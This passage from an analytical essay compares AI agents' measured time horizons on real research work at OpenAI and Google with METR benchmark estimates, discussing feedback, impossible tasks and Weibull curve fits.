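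That standard is demanding, since managers send back people's first drafts too. The results would be better evidence about a gap in recovery if employees and models received the same comments and had the same number of chances to revise.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates how often its agents completed tasks from its own research without help. Of the tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46%, up from 23% in March. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

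Feedback can't fully explain that difference, because code usually comes with tests and error messages. Serving code may be harder for agents because it has to fit into a large existing system that they don't know well. METR's contractors had the same difficulty with METR's code. OpenAI's researchers may also have started giving agents different tasks between March and October, which would affect the comparison over time.

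If an agent succeeds on 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, its 50% horizon on this work is probably near two or three hours. That is far below the 12 hours METR estimated on its own tasks for an older model, Opus 4.6. But the rise from 23% to 46% suggests that horizons on real work are growing quickly too. If κ were 0.7, the 50% horizon would have grown about 2.5 times in seven months, doubling roughly every five months.

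The gap looks larger for 80% horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal results from OpenAI and Google with horizons others had extrapolated from general benchmark scores. For the same models, the extrapolated 80% horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's other ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

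Some of this gap may come from impossible tasks, an objection that Naam discusses. Researchers sometimes give an agent a task that nobody could finish as described. If 15% of tasks are impossible, the agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With κ = 0.7, that alone makes the measured 80% horizon more than six times shorter. Benchmark designers usually remove impossible tasks, so this doesn't lower their figures.

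A single Weibull curve through OpenAI's two results, 80% success at 12 minutes and 46% at about three hours, has a κ of about 0.46. This is a rough estimate from two points, but it is much closer to the human 0.37 than to the 0.7 of agents on METR's tasks. The curve is more likely to be flat because the jobs at OpenAI vary so much, with some short ones that no agent can do and some long ones that are easy, than because agents there recover from their mistakes almost as well as people do.
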